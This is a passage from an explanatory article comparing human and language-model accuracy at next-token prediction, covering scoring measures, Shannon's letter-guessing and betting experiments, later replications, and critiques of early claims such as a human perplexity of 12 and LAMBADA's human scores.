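# Human versus language model accuracy at next-token prediction

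## What next-token prediction is and how it is scored

Next-token prediction is the task of predicting the next small piece of a text, called a token, from the text before it. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on this task first. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people try it in 1951 by guessing English text letter by letter, and researchers have since compared people and language models on the same passages. Whether people or models do better can depend on which of the usual scores researchers use.

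### Tokens and probabilities

Take the sentence "Anyhow, we left early." It has four words, but a language model works on tokens, the units into which a program called a tokenizer cuts the text. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, describe what the tokenizer of OpenAI's model GPT-4o does with ordinary English. Most words are one token each, usually with the space before them attached. The word "anyhow" is a single token in the middle of a sentence and two tokens, "Any" and "how", at the start of one. By those rules the sentence has seven tokens (the low bar marks a space that belongs to the token):

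Any | how | , | _we | _left | _early | .

The common method for making these cuts, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins that pair into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The resulting vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, with frequent words kept whole and rare ones left in pieces. A person would not expect from English grammar that "Any" would be a separate piece, so people who have to guess in a model's units are at a small disadvantage.

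A language model uses the text so far to assign each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1. After "Anyhow, we", a model might give "_left" a probability of 1/8, give "_should" and "_are" similar probabilities, and divide the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. The model outputs only these probabilities. A chatbot also has to choose a token when it writes, but scoring does not require that step.

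Predicting a text means repeating this at every position. Given "Any", the model spreads its probability over what might follow. Then the true token, "how", joins the context whether or not the model favoured it, and the model predicts again. A bad guess therefore does no damage further on, because the next prediction starts from the real text. The probabilities of the true tokens, multiplied together, give the probability of the whole text:

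p(t₁ … t_N) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(t_N | t₁ … t_N₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, and the upright bar means "given".

### Four scores

Top-1 accuracy asks only for a best guess:

top-1 accuracy = (positions where the likeliest token is the true one) ÷ N

Top-1 accuracy is easy to measure in both people and models, but it discards a lot of information. A predictor that made "_left" its first choice with a probability of 0.3 gets the same credit as one that gave it 0.99, and a predictor whose close second choice was correct gets no credit.

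Log loss uses the probability that the predictor gave to the true token:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The quantity inside the average, minus the logarithm of one token's probability, is that token's surprisal. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two bits and 1/8 costs three. Certainty costs nothing if it is right. A token that had a probability of zero and then turns up costs infinitely much. Lower is better, and this is the quantity that developers minimise when they train a model to predict text. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

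Perplexity is the same information on a different scale:

perplexity = 2^(log loss) = p(t₁ … t_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity converts the loss into a number of equally likely options. A perplexity of 4 means that the predictor did as well as someone choosing at random among four candidates each time. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports the perplexity of three very simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on 1.5 million more. The model that used only the overall frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Adding the previous word as context lowered it to 170, and adding the word before that lowered it to 109.

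Bits per character divides the total loss by the length of the text in characters instead of tokens:

bits per character = (N × log loss) ÷ (number of characters)

Suppose a model gives the last three tokens of the example sentence, "_left", "_early" and ".", probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The surprisals are 3, 2 and 1 bits, for a total of 6 bits. The log loss is their average, 2 bits, and the perplexity is 4. The three tokens have 12 characters, including spaces, so the loss per character is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5 bits.

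If another tokenizer splits "_early" into "_ear" and "ly", and the model gives the two pieces probabilities that again multiply to 1/4, the total is still 6 bits, but over four tokens. Log loss drops to 1.5 bits per token and perplexity to about 2.8, although the model predicts the words exactly as well as before. Bits per character stays at 0.5. This is why Jurafsky and Martin restrict comparisons of perplexity to models with identical vocabularies. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of scoring methods across ten languages, likewise rules out perplexity for comparing models with different tokenizers, but accepts bits per character if the test text is the same. Bits per character also fails for comparisons between languages. Chinese packs more meaning into each character than English does, and the study's Chinese models consistently came last on this measure.

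Many recent papers report bits per byte, where a byte is the unit computers use to store text. Plain English letters take one byte each, so bits per byte and bits per character are nearly equal for English. *Byte Language Models* (2026) explains the conversion from loss per token, which is to multiply the loss by the number of tokens and divide by the number of bytes.

Even bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored untrained models that gave every token the same probability. The scores differed even though none of the models had learned anything, because a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. They also examined a single network that other researchers had trained with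 85 different tokenizers on the same documents. Bits per byte had little to do with how well the trained models did on tests of grammar, mathematics and programming. A modest gap in bits per character between two models may therefore come from their tokenizers, and the same caution applies when comparing a person guessing letters with a model guessing tokens.

### Two predictors in opposite order

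Top-1 accuracy and perplexity can rank two predictors in opposite order. Suppose predictor A always gives the true token a probability of 0.4 and some wrong token 0.5. Predictor B gives the true token 0.9 at half of the positions and 0.01 at the other half, where it gives a wrong token a higher probability. B has the better top-1 accuracy (50% versus 0%), but A has the better perplexity (2.5 versus about 10.5, where lower is better).

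| | Probability of the true token | Top-1 accuracy | Log loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 every time | 0% | 1.32 bits | 2.5 |
| B | 0.9 half the time, 0.01 otherwise | 50% | 3.40 bits | about 10.5 |

B has much higher top-1 accuracy, since A never ranks the true token first, but A's perplexity is about four times lower. B loses 6.6 bits each time it gives the true token a probability of 0.01, while at each position it gets right, its loss is only a little over one bit lower than A's. B gives the true token more probability on average (0.455 against 0.4), but its perplexity is still worse because logarithmic loss rises steeply as the true token's probability approaches zero. To match A's perplexity, B would have to give the true token a probability of almost 0.18 at the positions it gets wrong.

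Neither predictor is realistic. Anyone who noticed that A's second choice always came true would swap its first two choices and have a perfect accuracy score. But the gap between the two measures is real, because they score different things. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses a biased coin to separate estimating a distribution from giving the best single answer. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who calls heads on every toss is right 60% of the time, while someone who calls heads on a random 60% of tosses, to match the coin, is right only 52% of the time. The best policy for accuracy is therefore to always choose the most likely outcome and ignore the other probabilities.

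Log loss is lowest when a predictor's stated probabilities match how often things happen, a property known as calibration. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, stating a probability of 0.6 for heads gives an average loss of 0.97 bits per toss, while stating 0.9 gives 1.42 bits. Accuracy is the same in both cases because heads is still the top guess.

The same distinction determines which kind of model belongs in the comparison. A base model, trained only on text prediction, is trained to match the distribution of what people write. Developers then usually tune it to follow instructions and produce answers that human judges rate highly. As Wagner and Abend point out, a reward for single answers is highest when all the probability is on the best one, even if developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier state. After this tuning, the model's probabilities are no longer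 straightforward estimates of how a stranger's text continues.

### The floor under every predictor

Even someone who knows the coin perfectly pays 0.97 bits per toss. That minimum is the coin's entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the true probability of each outcome x. For text, p is the true distribution of the next token given everything before it, and entropy is the lowest average log loss that any predictor with the same context could reach on that kind of text. Several continuations of "Anyhow, we" really are open to somebody who has only those words, and skill does not close them.

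A predictor's loss therefore splits into two parts. If m stands for the predictor's own probabilities,

log loss = H(p) + D(p‖m), with D(p‖m) = Σ p(x) × log₂ [p(x) ÷ m(x)]

The second term measures the predictor's error. It is never negative, and it is zero only when m equals p. The person who stated 0.9 for the coin has an average loss of 1.42 bits, of which 0.97 come from the coin's randomness and 0.45 from the person's error.

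The floor is the same for people and models if they see the same context, so the difference between their losses on a long enough text is the difference between their errors. One can therefore rank them without knowing the entropy of English. The ranking doesn't show how close either is to perfect, because the true distribution is unknown and nobody can calculate the floor without it. Any model's loss puts an upper limit on the floor, but Jurafsky and Martin note that even this estimate from a long sample assumes that the statistics of a language do not shift over time, and those of natural languages do. Top-1 accuracy has an unknown ceiling for the same reason. The ceiling for the coin is 60%, so a score of 50% on real text does not mean half of the best possible score.

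The floor applies only to predictors that have just the preceding text to go on. A model whose training data included the test passage can recall it, which makes the model's perplexity artificially low. The person who wrote the passage also has more to go on, and may have known how the sentence would end before typing it.

### Why people are hard to score

At each position, a model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a program can compute all four scores from these probabilities. A person can name a best guess, which is only enough to compute top-1 accuracy.

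Human perplexity is hard to measure partly because the vocabulary is so large. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, as Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, a study from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research. At one second per token, a person would need about fourteen hours to write down probabilities for a single position. Asking only for the probability of the true token would be much quicker, but it would reveal the answer. Perplexity also can't be calculated from accuracy, because a predictor with a top-1 accuracy of 50% can have any perplexity above about 1.4, depending on the probabilities it gives to the true tokens.

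Small probabilities are especially hard for people to estimate, because few have any practice in telling a one-in-a-hundred continuation from a one-in-a-thousand one. Giving a token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds 3.3 bits to the loss whenever that token occurs.

Human perplexity "must be estimated indirectly", as Shlegeris and colleagues put it. Shannon worked from the number of guesses people needed to reach the right letter. The Redwood group asked people which of two tokens was likelier. Psychologists often collect a single next word from each of many people and treat the share who gave a word as its probability. All of these methods need assumptions to convert what people did into the probabilities they would have given, and the accuracy of the resulting estimate depends on those assumptions.

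The people in such experiments guess at text that someone else wrote, but much of the interest in the comparison is about the writers. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) asks whether the difficulty of predicting all the text on the Internet is limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. The experiments raise the related question of whether a system that predicts human text better than people do thereby surpasses the people who wrote it.

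## Letter-guessing and betting experiments since 1951

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon set out to measure the entropy of English, not to compare people with machines. He used an alphabet of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If every symbol is equally likely, the entropy is 4.75 bits per symbol. Taking into account how common each symbol is lowers the estimate to 4.03 bits, and also taking into account the two preceding symbols lowers it to about 3.1. Shannon had no frequency tables for longer sequences, so he had people play a guessing game, which drew on what English speakers know about which letters follow which without ever having counted them.

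### How the guessing game works

The experimenter picks a passage that the subject has not read. The subject guesses the next symbol until they get it right. The experimenter then records the number of guesses and adds the symbol to the visible text, and the subject moves on to the next one. In one run of 102 symbols, Shannon's subject needed one guess 79 times, two guesses 8 times, three guesses 3 times, and more than five guesses 8 times. Mistakes were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text can continue in several ways.

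To find out how much context helps, Shannon took 100 samples of fifteen letters each from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject could consult letter-frequency tables, a list of common words and a dictionary. In a similar test, the subject had 100 letters of context. With two letters known, the first guess was right in 36 samples out of 100. With five letters it was right in 58, with fourteen in 60, and with a hundred in 80. Of the remaining 20, 7 took two guesses and 13 took more.

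Shannon's 1951 paper does not name its subjects, but it thanks his wife, Mary, and his colleague B. M. Oliver for help with the experiments. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) states that his wife was the only subject. If so, Shannon's well-known estimate of the entropy of English rests on one person's guesses at text from one book. Shannon noted that scores were generally somewhat poorer for newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than for ordinary literary prose.

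### From guess counts to bits

The list of guess numbers contains all the information in the passage. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject, who would guess the same letters in the same order. Given the list 1, 1, 5, 1, the twin could write down a first guess, another first guess, a fifth guess and a first guess, and so recover the text. The entropy of the text therefore can't be higher than the entropy of the numbers. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, this gives an upper bound:

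upper bound = −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

It holds however badly the person guesses. The lower bound is harder to prove and depends on more assumptions:

lower bound = Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i

Suppose that a subject needs one guess for 80% of the letters, two guesses for 10% and three guesses for 10%. Then

upper bound = 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.92 bits

lower bound = 1 × 0.7 × 0 + 2 × 0 × 1 + 3 × 0.1 × 1.58 = 0.48 bits

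Two different texts could produce these shares. In the first, three letters have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at every position, so the average entropy is 0.92 bits per letter. In the second, the next letter is certain at 70% of positions, and three letters are equally likely at the other 30%. The first guess is right at every certain position and at a third of the others, which also gives 80%. But the certain letters have zero entropy, so the average is only 0.3 × 1.585 = 0.48 bits. The two texts give the same guess counts because a correct guess is scored the same way whether the person was sure of the letter or had a hunch.

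With 100 letters of context, Shannon's lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, which he summarized as on the order of one bit. With fourteen letters, they were 1.2 and 2.1. Each figure comes from only a hundred samples, and the noise is visible. His upper bound rose from 1.7 bits with thirteen letters to 2.1 with fourteen, although in theory neither bound can rise as the context grows.

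### Whether Shannon measured people or an ideal predictor

The proof of the lower bound applies to an ideal predictor, which always guesses letters in order of their true probabilities, but the counts came from a person. Debowski (2018) states in lecture slides on the entropy of language that human counts can replace the ideal ones if human guesses are close to the optimal strategy.

The lower bound can fail when a reader misses a pattern in the text. Suppose a hidden rule fixes every letter, and a reader who has not noticed it needs one guess for 80% of the letters, two for 10% and three for the other 10%. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.48 bits, but the entropy of the text is zero.

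Shannon saw the problem but argued that the formula also errs in the opposite direction. It is exact only if, at every position, some letters are equally likely and all the others are impossible. English is not like that, so the true entropy should lie above the bound. Rough calculations, which he did not publish, indicated that this gap more than made up for the subject's imperfect guessing. His experiment also contained a small sign of that imperfection. A text has the same entropy read forwards or backwards, but on samples of 101 letters, the subject's first guess was right 70 times going forwards and 66 times going backwards.

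Ren and colleagues interpret the lower figure more strictly, as a limit only on the upper bound and not directly on the entropy of English. That seems right, and it matters for the comparison with machines because a model that scored 0.5 bits with 100 letters of context would not contradict anything Shannon proved.

The two bounds make more sense as limits on the guesser's log loss. If someone guesses letters in the order of their own probabilities, and those probabilities are calibrated, the same proof puts their log loss between the bounds. So Shannon's subject would have had a log loss of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character if she had been able to state calibrated probabilities. If she was overconfident or too cautious, her loss could have been above 1.3.

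A program can indicate where in such a range the loss is likely to be, because its probabilities are known. This idea comes from *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, an unpublished paper that describes a simple letter-based model playing the guessing game. On the largest input, the model's guess counts gave bounds of 1.42 and 2.45 bits, while its actual loss was 2.06, about 62% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. This fraction fell as the input grew. The paper assumes that it would be below 60% for natural language and concludes that the entropy of English is under about 1.0 bits. The assumption is a guess, since the model used only letters and had no information about words or grammar.

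### Betting on the next letter

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, removed the gap between the bounds by having people bet. A subject starts with a capital of 1 and divides all of it among the 27 symbols. The stake on the true symbol pays 27 times its amount, and the other stakes are lost. The subject then divides the new capital among the symbols for the next letter. If b(xᵢ) is the share of the capital that the subject put on the letter that came next, the capital after n letters is

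Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b(x₁) × b(x₂) × … × b(xₙ)

and the estimate of the entropy is

log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ Sₙ

The estimate is the log loss of the stakes. A subject who spreads the money evenly keeps a capital of 1 and has a loss of 4.75 bits per letter. One who always bets 40% of the capital on the correct letter multiplies it by 10.8 each time, for a loss of 1.32 bits. The money has to be imaginary because a subject with a loss of 1.3 bits per letter would have a capital of about 10⁷⁸ after 75 letters.

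Stakes reveal probabilities because honest stakes make the capital grow fastest. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, a set of lecture slides, derives the average growth per bet for a gambler whose stakes b differ from the true probabilities p. With 27 equally priced symbols it is

growth = log₂ 27 − H(p) − D(p‖b)

The last term is again the predictor's error, here the extra loss from staking the wrong amounts. For the earlier subject, whose first, second and third choices come true 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, stakes of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.92 bits. An overconfident subject with the same choices who stakes 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.35 bits, and a timid one who stakes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has a loss of 1.2 bits. Both have higher losses even though they know just as much about which letter is most likely. The betting result therefore measures both knowledge of English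 and skill at handling odds, and it remains an upper limit on the entropy.

Twelve subjects each spent about five hours betting on 75 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report individual results of 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. A weighted average of all the subjects' bets gave 1.25, slightly better than the best individual, which can happen when people make different mistakes. Tune quotes 1.34 bits, the figure for the subjects' average winnings. Dividing the best subject's capital by twelve already gives that figure, since 1.29 + (log₂ 12) ÷ 75 = 1.34.

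Ren and colleagues describe a further test in which two subjects bet on 220 letters from a popular psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30 bits.

These figures agree well with the top of Shannon's range, but the samples are tiny. Staking 1% instead of 10% on a single letter that then occurs raises a subject's average over 75 letters by 0.04 bits, as much as the gap between the best individual and the group. The group figure is also not any one person's score, so the individual range is better for comparing a typical reader with a model. In that range, the worst subject's loss was almost 50% higher than the best one's.

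Researchers long assumed that people predicted text better than programs did. In the 1990s Kontoyiannis, an information theorist at Stanford, opened a note by asking what made humans so much more efficient than machines at estimating entropy. Teahan and Cleary thought that the gap was smaller than it looked, partly because researchers had tested people on 27 symbols and programs on full computer text. They used a compression program that counts which characters have followed each sequence of up to five characters, and they trained it on 6.4 million characters by the same biographer. On the 75 letters from the betting experiment its loss was 1.73 bits, which was better than the weakest of the twelve people but clearly worse than the best. The comparison is unusually clean because the program and the people predicted the same passage in the same alphabet, but 75 letters is a small sample for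 both.

### Larger experiments online

Ren and colleagues ran the guessing game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first tried the betting version, but most people abandoned it because it requires odds on all 27 symbols for every letter. In the guessing version, 683 people guessed 172,954 characters in 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The number of guesses allowed for each sentence was equal to its length, so most sessions ended before the end of the sentence.

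First guesses were correct less than 20% of the time with no context and almost 80% of the time with around 100 characters, close to Shannon's result. The upper bound from all the data reached its lowest reliable value, 1.41 bits, at 70 characters. A fitted curve that assumes the loss falls towards a limit as the context grows gave 1.39 bits for unlimited context.

To test how sample size affects the estimate, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 sessions from their own data. The estimates for unlimited context mostly fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits, with a mean of 1.34. With 1,000 sessions, the mean was 1.41. Small samples give figures that are too low because they tend to miss the rare letters that take many guesses. Shannon's 1.3 may therefore be lower than his method would have given with more data. Other small replications had already given higher figures than his. Ren and colleagues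 report that Jamison and Jamison (1968) found 1.63 and 1.67 bits for two subjects with 100 characters of context, and that eight subjects tested by Moradi and colleagues (1998) ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits with 32 characters.

The main estimate of the Mechanical Turk study is lower, at 1.22 bits, because it uses only the 1,000 best sessions. The researchers reasoned that entropy concerns the best possible prediction, so bored or careless participants should not count. But each session is one person guessing one sentence, so selecting the best sessions also selects easy sentences and lucky guesses. This lowers the estimate even if every participant is equally good. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may also have looked up the sentences.

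A similar experiment in Ukrainian shows how much the selection matters. For *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) recruited 184 volunteers, mostly through Telegram. The text was 136 sentences from five news articles, written in an alphabet of 33 letters and the space. Volunteers saw the first 70 characters of each sentence and correctly completed 17,023 characters beyond them. The researchers excluded 30 sessions with suspiciously good results, then dropped the worst 65% of the rest. The remaining data gave an upper bound on entropy of 1.20 bits per character.

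| Sessions kept | Upper bound, bits per character |
|---|---|
| All, after removal of the suspicious ones | 1.83 |
| Best 50% | 1.38 |
| Best 35% (the reported figure) | 1.20 |
| Best 20% | 0.90 |
| Best 10% | 0.33 |

This series has no natural stopping point. The researchers chose 65% partly because it gave one of the narrowest margins of error, and partly because volunteers are less committed than paid workers. Both reasons are sensible, but the resulting figure is no longer an upper bound in Shannon's sense, and its closeness to the 1.22 bits for English may be a coincidence of where the two groups set their cutoffs.

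Lavreniuk and colleagues also ran nine language models on the same sentences, with the same short contexts. The articles were published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. The smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had a loss of 0.98 bits per character. The 27-billion-parameter version had the best result, 0.72. All nine models scored better than the volunteers did in the selected sessions, and much better than they did in the full set. Unlike the volunteers, the models also had to predict capital letters and punctuation, which normally makes the task harder in English text.

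The human and model figures are still not fully comparable. The models' figures are log losses, which reward confidence in correct predictions, while the human figure comes from guess counts and ignores confidence. If the selected people were calibrated and their loss lay 60% of the way between the bounds, as in the simulated game, it would be at least 0.96 bits, about the same as the weakest models' loss and well above the best models'. With this rough correction, the larger models probably still lead even the best third of the sessions, but the smallest may not.

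The Ukrainian study's lower bound of 0.60 bits is not comparable with Shannon's 0.6, because Lavreniuk and colleagues give a different formula, Σ qᵢ × log₂ i, which never produces a higher value than his. For the shares 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it gives 0.26 bits instead of 0.48. A model that predicts better than people can also score below a bound calculated from human guesses, so a score close to the bound does not show that a model is too closely fitted to news writing, contrary to the paper's suggestion.

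### Model estimates for English

By 2019 a model had gone below the human figures for English. Ren and colleagues cite a loss of 1.08 bits per character for Transformer-XL, a neural language model, on Wikipedia text reduced to the same 27 symbols. They concluded that people may not be able to outperform models at guessing characters, but noted that the model used several hundred characters of context and that its probabilities allowed a tighter measurement than guess counts do.

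In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, a paper from December 2025, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured how the loss falls as the context grows. They tested four models with one to eight billion parameters, including one they had trained themselves, on web pages with an alphabet of 93 characters. The fairest comparison with Shannon's subject is at 100 characters of context, where the models' losses fell within Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits. The ranges therefore do not show whether people or models predict better.

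On web pages and Wikipedia, the losses kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters of context, as a growing share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. Poetry had a higher loss and seemed to level off. A figure for a model with thousands of characters of context therefore cannot be compared with one for a person who has seen a line or two. People also improve with more context, at least up to 100 characters in the Mechanical Turk data, but that experiment cannot show how much they would gain from another twenty pages.

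*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, February 2026) scored a much larger model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, on 925 stories from the online forum Reddit. The model's loss was 3.69 bits per token (2.56 in natural logarithms), or 0.92 bits per character at four characters per token. The loss was lower on children's stories and higher on modern poetry.

Such differences between kinds of text can outweigh a modest gap between people and models. The biography Shannon used is easy to predict. Teahan and Cleary's compressor needed 2.01 bits per character for the whole volume, without prior training, and 2.24 for a novel by Thomas Hardy. They also found that reducing ordinary text to 27 symbols improved compression by about 10%. The published figures for people and older programs benefit from this reduction, while the recent English models also had to predict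 punctuation, digits and capitals.

Models, on the other hand, can benefit from having been trained on the test text. Related text helps too, even without outright copying. When Teahan and Cleary trained their compressor on other writing by the same biographer, its loss on his last chapter fell from 2.40 to 1.60 bits. Modern models are trained on far more text. Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model on a filtered part of the web collection they used to test it, and they say they can't tell whether the differences between genres come from the texts themselves or from the models' training data. The Reddit stories come from a collection published in 2018, so a model from 2024 may well have been trained on some of them. Shannon's subject, by contrast, was supposed to get passages she did not know.

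The Ukrainian experiment avoids most of these problems because it tested people and models on the same recent sentences. It is the strongest evidence here that models predict letters better than people do. The English figures are consistent with that result but do not establish it on their own, because no two of them were measured with the same text, alphabet and context.

### From letters to tokens

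Most of the later comparisons use tokens, so it helps to convert the letter results. If a token has 4.5 characters on average, including the space, then a loss of h bits per character becomes 4.5 × h bits per token, and

perplexity per token = 2^(4.5 × h)

For Shannon's range, this gives a perplexity between about 6.5 (2^2.7) and 58 (2^5.85). The whole range is below the human perplexity that the Redwood researchers later estimated from comparisons of two tokens.

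| Result | Bits per character | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, lower bound | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| Shannon, upper bound | 1.3 | 58 |
| Cover and King, all subjects combined | 1.25 | 49 |
| Cover and King, best subject | 1.29 | 56 |
| Cover and King, worst subject | 1.90 | 375 |
| Ren and colleagues, all sessions, 70 characters | 1.41 | 80 |
| Ren and colleagues, best 1,000 sessions | 1.22 | 45 |

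Converting bits per character to perplexity magnifies small differences. An extra 0.1 bits per character multiplies the perplexity by 1.37, and the twelve people in the betting experiment, whose scores look fairly similar in bits, differ in perplexity by a factor of almost seven. The assumed token length matters nearly as much. Scheibner and colleagues measured averages from 3.6 characters per token in poetry to 4.8 on web pages, and with 4.8 the top of Shannon's range would be 76 instead of 58.

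Llama-3.3-70B had a perplexity of about 13 on the Reddit stories, a figure that needs no conversion from letters. This is within Shannon's range and far below every human figure in the table that comes from an upper bound or from bets. However, the model could use all the earlier text in a story of up to about 2,500 tokens, while 100 letters of context are only about 22 tokens.

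## Two early claims that people predict better than models

Two claims that people predict text better than the best language models circulated in 2019 and 2020. One was that humans have a perplexity of 12 per word, compared with 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3. The other was that people score almost perfectly on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Neither claim came from an experiment in which people and models predicted the same ordinary text.

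### A human perplexity of 12

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the figure of 12 in a 2020 presentation on GPT-3. It comes from *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*, by Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017). The researchers measured how human the models' writing looked, without having anyone predict text.

They trained 24 language models on newspaper text from a collection called the 1 Billion Word benchmark. The simplest models counted three-word sequences, and the most advanced were LSTMs, a type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. The researchers then took 400 other sentences from the collection and kept only the first eight words of each. Every model finished the sentences by repeatedly adding the word it considered likeliest. Finally, 288 people rated these completions, mixed with the original sentences, from 0 ("clearly unhuman")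 to 3 ("clearly human"). Each model received a score:

human judgment score = (number of sentences rated 3) ÷ (number of sentences rated 0)

The weakest model had a perplexity of 303 and a score of 0.11, while the best had a perplexity of 33.6 and a score of 3.51. The original newspaper sentences scored 7.95. To convert that score to a perplexity, the researchers fitted a cubic curve to the models' scores against the logarithm of their perplexities and extended it to 7.95, which gave a perplexity of 12.

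No model in the study had a perplexity below 33.6, so the data do not constrain the curve between 12 and 33.6. The curve fits the 24 models well overall, but the scores of the strongest ones are uneven. The model with the second-best perplexity, 35.9, scored only 1.54, while a model with a perplexity of 54.5 scored 1.86.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. By a rough calculation, a straight line through that last model and the best one, with perplexity on a logarithmic scale, reaches 7.95 at a perplexity of about 9. If the score is also on a logarithmic scale, the line reaches 7.95 at about 18, which would have put people barely ahead of GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the figure of 12 mainly because of this extrapolation.

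Better models would have shortened the extrapolation, but the result still would not have measured human prediction, because raters can give high marks to text that is very hard to predict. One test sentence began "Wednesday was the first day at school for". The newspaper's version went on to name a set of quadruplets, while a simple model continued with "the first time in the history of the world". The newspaper's ending looks human, but hardly any reader would have predicted it.

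The target of 7.95 also depends on how strict the raters were. They judged quite a few real newspaper sentences to be clearly unhuman, which Shen and colleagues attributed to unusual content, professional terms and stray marks from text processing. If the raters had put half as many of these sentences in the lowest category, the score would have been about 16 and the curve would have given a perplexity below 12, although nobody's ability to predict text would have changed.

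Shen and colleagues describe 12 as the estimated perplexity of a language model that could pass their rating test, but they list it in their results as "Human (estimated)". The 7.95 is based on sentences written by journalists and doesn't directly measure how well a reader would have guessed the journalists' next words.

The paper points out that a perplexity of 12 agrees with Shannon's work. Taking 0.648 bits per character as his lower bound and 5.5 characters per word gives 11.8. But his upper bound of 1.3 bits gives 142 at the same word length, so 12 matches only the bottom of a very wide range. Cover and King's subjects, who stated odds, did much worse, with combined bets that correspond to about 117 per word. Even allowing for the different kind of text and the difficulty of setting odds, a tenfold difference is a good reason to doubt the figure of 12.

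The human and GPT-3 figures also come from different texts. The LessWrong discussion thread *Where is human level on text prediction? (GPTs task)* traced Omohundro's sources and found that the 20.5 for GPT-3 was for the Penn Treebank. The mismatch matters little. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 on the Penn Treebank and 42.2 on the 1 Billion Word benchmark, so GPT-3 would probably have looked slightly worse if both figures had come from the same collection.

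### How LAMBADA selected its passages

LAMBADA does involve people guessing words. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) tests whether language models can use a whole passage and not just the latest sentence. The passages come from unpublished novels and have about five sentences each, and the task is to guess the last word. In one passage, the narrator eats toast and fruit for breakfast under a tree and says that even the water was tasty. The last sentence begins "It almost made up for the lack of", and the missing word is "coffee", which is hard to guess from that sentence alone.

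To find such passages, the researchers first removed any whose last word was fairly easy for simple language models. They used four models and dropped a passage if any of them gave the word a probability of at least 0.00175. Human readers then filtered a random sample of the rest:

1. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word. If the guess was wrong, the researchers dropped the passage.
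2. A second person did the same, with the same consequence.
3. Up to ten more people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. If any of them found the word, the researchers dropped the passage.

More than 200,000 passages entered the first step. Only about one in 25 survived all three, which left 10,022.

LAMBADA therefore contains only passages whose last word two people out of two guessed correctly. This selection fixed the human score at 100% before the researchers tested any model on the finished set. *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tested a third reader, a native English speaker on the research team, who guessed the last word correctly in 86 of 100 LAMBADA passages.

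The researchers' own figures show how selection produced this score. The first step removed 84–86% of the passages, so the first reader was right only about 15% of the time. The second step removed another 6–7% of the original total, so the second reader was right on a little over half of the passages the first had guessed correctly. Chu's reader, who saw only the remaining passages, got 86% right.

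These readers may have been equally skilled. Suppose that 10 of 100 passages are so clear that everyone guesses the word, and each reader has a 10% chance on each of the other 90. The first reader gets 19 right on average. The second reader, given only those 19, gets the 10 clear passages and about one of the other nine, or 57%. A third reader, given only the passages that both guessed correctly, scores 93%. The scores rise because each round of selection removes most of the passages that readers can only guess by luck.

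### The same tests without selection

Paperno and colleagues also made a control set of about 5,000 passages of the same length from the same novels, without any filtering. Chu's reader guessed 100 of these and was right 36 times. The models show the opposite pattern, because the first filter removed passages that similar models found easy:

| Predictor | Unfiltered passages | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
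| Chu and colleagues' reader | 36% | 86% |
| LSTM (2016) | 21.9% | 0% |
| Model using short word sequences (2016) | 19.1% | 0.1% |
| Chu and colleagues' best system (2017) | 9.3% | 49.0% |

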